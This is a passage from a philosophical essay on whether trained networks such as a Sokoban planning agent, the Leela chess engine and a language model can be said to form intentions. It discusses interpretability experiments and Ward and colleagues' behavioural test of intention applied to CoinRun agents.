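Williams treats the active features for other rhymes as evidence against commitment. Friedman and Duede use the same finding to show how easily a feature can be misread. They reply that people often commit to one plan while keeping another in reserve, and that the reserve plan can affect how they carry out the first. For example, a couple who have settled on a picnic may choose the park next to the museum in case it rains, without being any less committed to the picnic.

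This is right about people, but it makes commitment harder to detect, because a fallback and a rival option that hasn't been ruled out can both remain active. They should differ in when they take effect. A rival affects the current choice, so strengthening it a little makes the first option less likely. A fallback may shape the details of the first plan, but it shouldn't make that plan less likely while it is working.

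In Cruz's chess puzzles, the second line looks more like a rival to the first than a fallback. Disturbing a later move in the second line often made the network more likely to choose the first, before anything had gone wrong with either. The language model's alternative rhymes may also be rivals. A person doesn't switch to a fallback by chance, but Williams notes that the program picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt could produce "rabbit" on one run and "habit" on another.

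A more promising candidate is the path channel in the Sokoban network that seems to hold alternative routes. Researchers could wait until a box's main route was complete, then disable this channel in one of two copies of the network. If the alternatives were fallbacks, both copies should follow the same route until a wall blocked it, and the intact copy should then recover faster. If the alternatives were still competing with the main route, disabling the channel might strengthen the main route immediately.

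### Which Sokoban tests vary the setting?

Friedman and Duede suggest varying a language model's training, prompt, available tools and earlier conversation. Sokoban researchers have made a rough equivalent of each change. They retrained the network with the option of standing still, gave it unusual boards, and erased or rewrote its memory. Some of the boards had no character, some had extra boxes and targets, and some had walls that appeared or vanished during play.

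These tests are good evidence that the box features are part of a general method for finding routes rather than a set of memorized solutions. Most of the tests are less useful for telling an intention from a desire, since an agent that only favoured its current route would also have to find routes on strange boards. The test with vanishing walls comes closest to separating the two, but Bush and colleagues show only five examples.

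The final stage of FAR.AI's network, which turns the contents of the last layer into a move, works only on boards of the size used in training. For larger boards, the researchers replaced it with a small probe that correctly predicted the network's next move 77.9 per cent of the time. If the character strays from its route on a large board, the cause may be the probe rather than the plan.

Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network of the same design that played a simplified version of Pac-Man, and in other networks with more or fewer ticks per move. This shows that planning doesn't depend on one game or one exact design. But the Pac-Man network is a different agent from the Sokoban network, so studying it can't establish whether a particular box feature keeps the same role when circumstances change.

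No one has yet varied the stakes for a single trained network. In the example of the host and her guests, changing the stakes separated the two states. In Sokoban, researchers could train a network on levels where a number on the board sets the penalty for each step, then raise that number once the network had settled on a long route. A preference for the route should weaken as the penalty rises, whereas an intention to take it might survive a small increase but not a large one.

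### Intention without an inner plan

Some definitions of intention don't refer to an agent's internal features. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define the intention *with which* an agent acts. (This is Francis Rhys Ward, not the Ward who wrote about directive representation.) In the simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

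The definition separates aims from side effects. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want to start the fire if the money were guaranteed, but he would still want to if only the destruction of the car were guaranteed. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

In terms of reward, the condition is roughly

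*reward from the chosen course ≤ reward from the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed*

In an invented Sokoban example, suppose the network can push the last box onto its target in 14 steps, earning 11 − 1.4 = 9.6 points. If it instead paces up and down until the game stops after 20 steps, it earns −2.0. If the box were guaranteed to reach the target on the fourteenth step anyway, pacing would also earn 9.6, so the condition holds for getting the box onto the target. Pushing the box also empties its old square. If only the empty square were guaranteed, pacing would still earn −2.0, so emptying the square is a side effect.

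The full definition lets a set of outcomes meet the condition together, because an agent may act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. It also requires the set to be as small as possible, to exclude side effects. Necessary steps towards an outcome count as intended too. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were guaranteed. By the same reasoning, the Sokoban network intends the pushes that its route requires.

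Researchers often can't calculate an agent's rewards in this way, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which checks whether the agent changes what it does when an outcome is guaranteed. They apply it to agents that play CoinRun, a video game about collecting a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. It still ran to the end of the level when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so the coin was not a sufficient reason for its run. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that this second agent intended to get the coin.

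The Sokoban network would probably pass the test for putting boxes on targets. Once a box is on its target, the network usually turns to another box; otherwise it would solve few levels. FAR.AI's memoryless network would probably pass too, although it can't carry a plan from one move to the next.

Researchers could take the position where Leela sacrifices the knight and move Black's pawn to the square where it would have captured the knight. If the rook could then give mate at once and Leela played that move, that would suggest Leela had originally moved the knight to draw the pawn away. Jenner and colleagues instead changed positions so that the winning move no longer worked, so their experiments don't settle why Leela moved the knight.

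On this definition, simplicity is hardly an obstacle to having intentions. A thermostat turns the boiler off when sunshine warms the room, so by the behavioural test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents.

The behavioural test provably agrees with the definition based on reward if the agent always chooses the best policy, no matter what researchers change, and switches policies only when the new one earns strictly more reward. The Sokoban network violates the second condition. Moving its character by one square can change the network's plan even when the new plan is no better. Taken literally, the test could imply that the network had intended its character to be on a certain square, when the change in behaviour was only a quirk. Leela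 violates the first condition whenever it finds a winning line but plays a losing move.

The definition also leaves out intentions for the future, the kind that interests Bratman most. Ward and colleagues say that their notion is distinct from these. On the Sokoban level with two equally long routes, going down first and going right first earn the same reward even when no outcome is guaranteed. If these are the only two options, the network doesn't go down instead of right for the sake of any outcome, so on this definition it has no intention that favours one route. Yet settling on one option matters most when the options are equally good.
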